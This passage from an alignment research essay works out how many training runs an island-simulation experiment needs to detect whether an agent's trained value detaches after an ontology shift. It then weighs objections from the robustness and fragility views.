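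On the island, the copies in different arms come from the same training run, so the experimenter can compare them in pairs, which removes differences in how well each run learned the value. The permutation test then calculates how often a total difference at least this large would arise if each pair's difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. With five pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, so the result cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05. With six pairs the minimum is 0.031, and with eight it is 0.008.

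How many runs a difference needs depends on how much runs vary. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the 5% level, when scores within each arm have a standard deviation of s, the usual approximation is

runs per arm ≈ 15.7 × (s / d)²

With a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a difference of 5 points takes 16 runs per arm, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes about 99. For a 15-point difference, the formula gives:

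| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 2 |
| 7 points | 4 |
| 10 points | 7 |
| 15 points | 16 |
| 20 points | 28 |

The smallest numbers are too low, because the formula assumes that the experimenter knows the standard deviation. With two runs per arm, there are only six ways to divide the four runs between the arms, far too few for a permutation test. The ranges that Jose and Stastny report suggest standard deviations of roughly 9 points with the documents and 5 points without. If referent scores varied about as much, five or six runs per arm might be enough.

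The runs may vary much more, however. If chance determines whether an ontology shift detaches values, an average drop of 15 points could mean that about one run in five fell from 90% to 10% while the rest didn't change. The standard deviation in that arm would be about 31 points, and the experiment would need about 35 runs per arm. The experimenter would need 15 runs just to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one that fell. Scores that fall into two clusters also violate the assumptions of the usual tests. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer warn in *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) that such violations can make estimates of error inaccurate. Counting the runs that fell and publishing every run's score would be better.

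Small groups of runs can also differ by chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs with identical settings, split into two groups of five. A t-test comparing the groups across all of training gave a p-value of 0.0016. Successive points in a training run are not independent, so the test probably overstated the difference, but the two average learning curves were far apart.

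Additional runs can take fairly little compute if the model is small. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports about 1,094 rounds of data generation, fine-tuning and testing in roughly 518 GPU-hours, or about half a GPU-hour each. Training an agent by reinforcement learning on thousands of islands would take far more. The five runs per condition in that study also shared one dataset, so its error bars do not cover the effect of using different text. The island experimenter should write a new set of field guides for each run. Otherwise, 35 runs might only give a precise estimate of the effect of one phrase in the guides.

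### Objections from both sides

Supporters of the robustness view could object that the trained value is too simple. An agent that has learned to protect one lineage on one kind of island has seen far fewer examples and arguments for its value than pretraining text contains about honesty. If its value detached, that might be little evidence about the values developers care about. The experimenter could respond by adding more islands, more reasons for the goal and more odd births to the training. If the damage shrank steadily as the value became richer, the objection would be right, and the experiment would show roughly how rich a value has to be. If the damage didn't shrink, the objection would be much weaker, though pretraining would still be a far richer source than any set of islands.

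Supporters of the fragility view could make a more serious objection. The simulator can record the referent only because lineage and skin colour are plain facts about the creatures. On Yudkowsky's account, concepts of this kind are the most likely to survive, while human values are heavily reflective. The design would then have a known referent only because it tests a value that nobody expects to be in much danger. People also invented the shift and can understand it, and the agent chooses between two burrows instead of searching thousands of plans.

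The experimenter can increase the number of plans and use larger models, but the problem with reflective values is harder to fix. The experimenter could add a simulated keeper to the island, make the keeper's satisfaction depend on a hidden formula, and train the agent to do what would satisfy the keeper. The referent would then be a fact about a mind, and the experimenter could still read it from the simulator. This would be closer to kindness than a lineage is, but the keeper's mind would still be far simpler than a person's. If the agent lost the referent on the plain version of the island, that would therefore be stronger evidence for the fragility view than the referent's survival would be against it.
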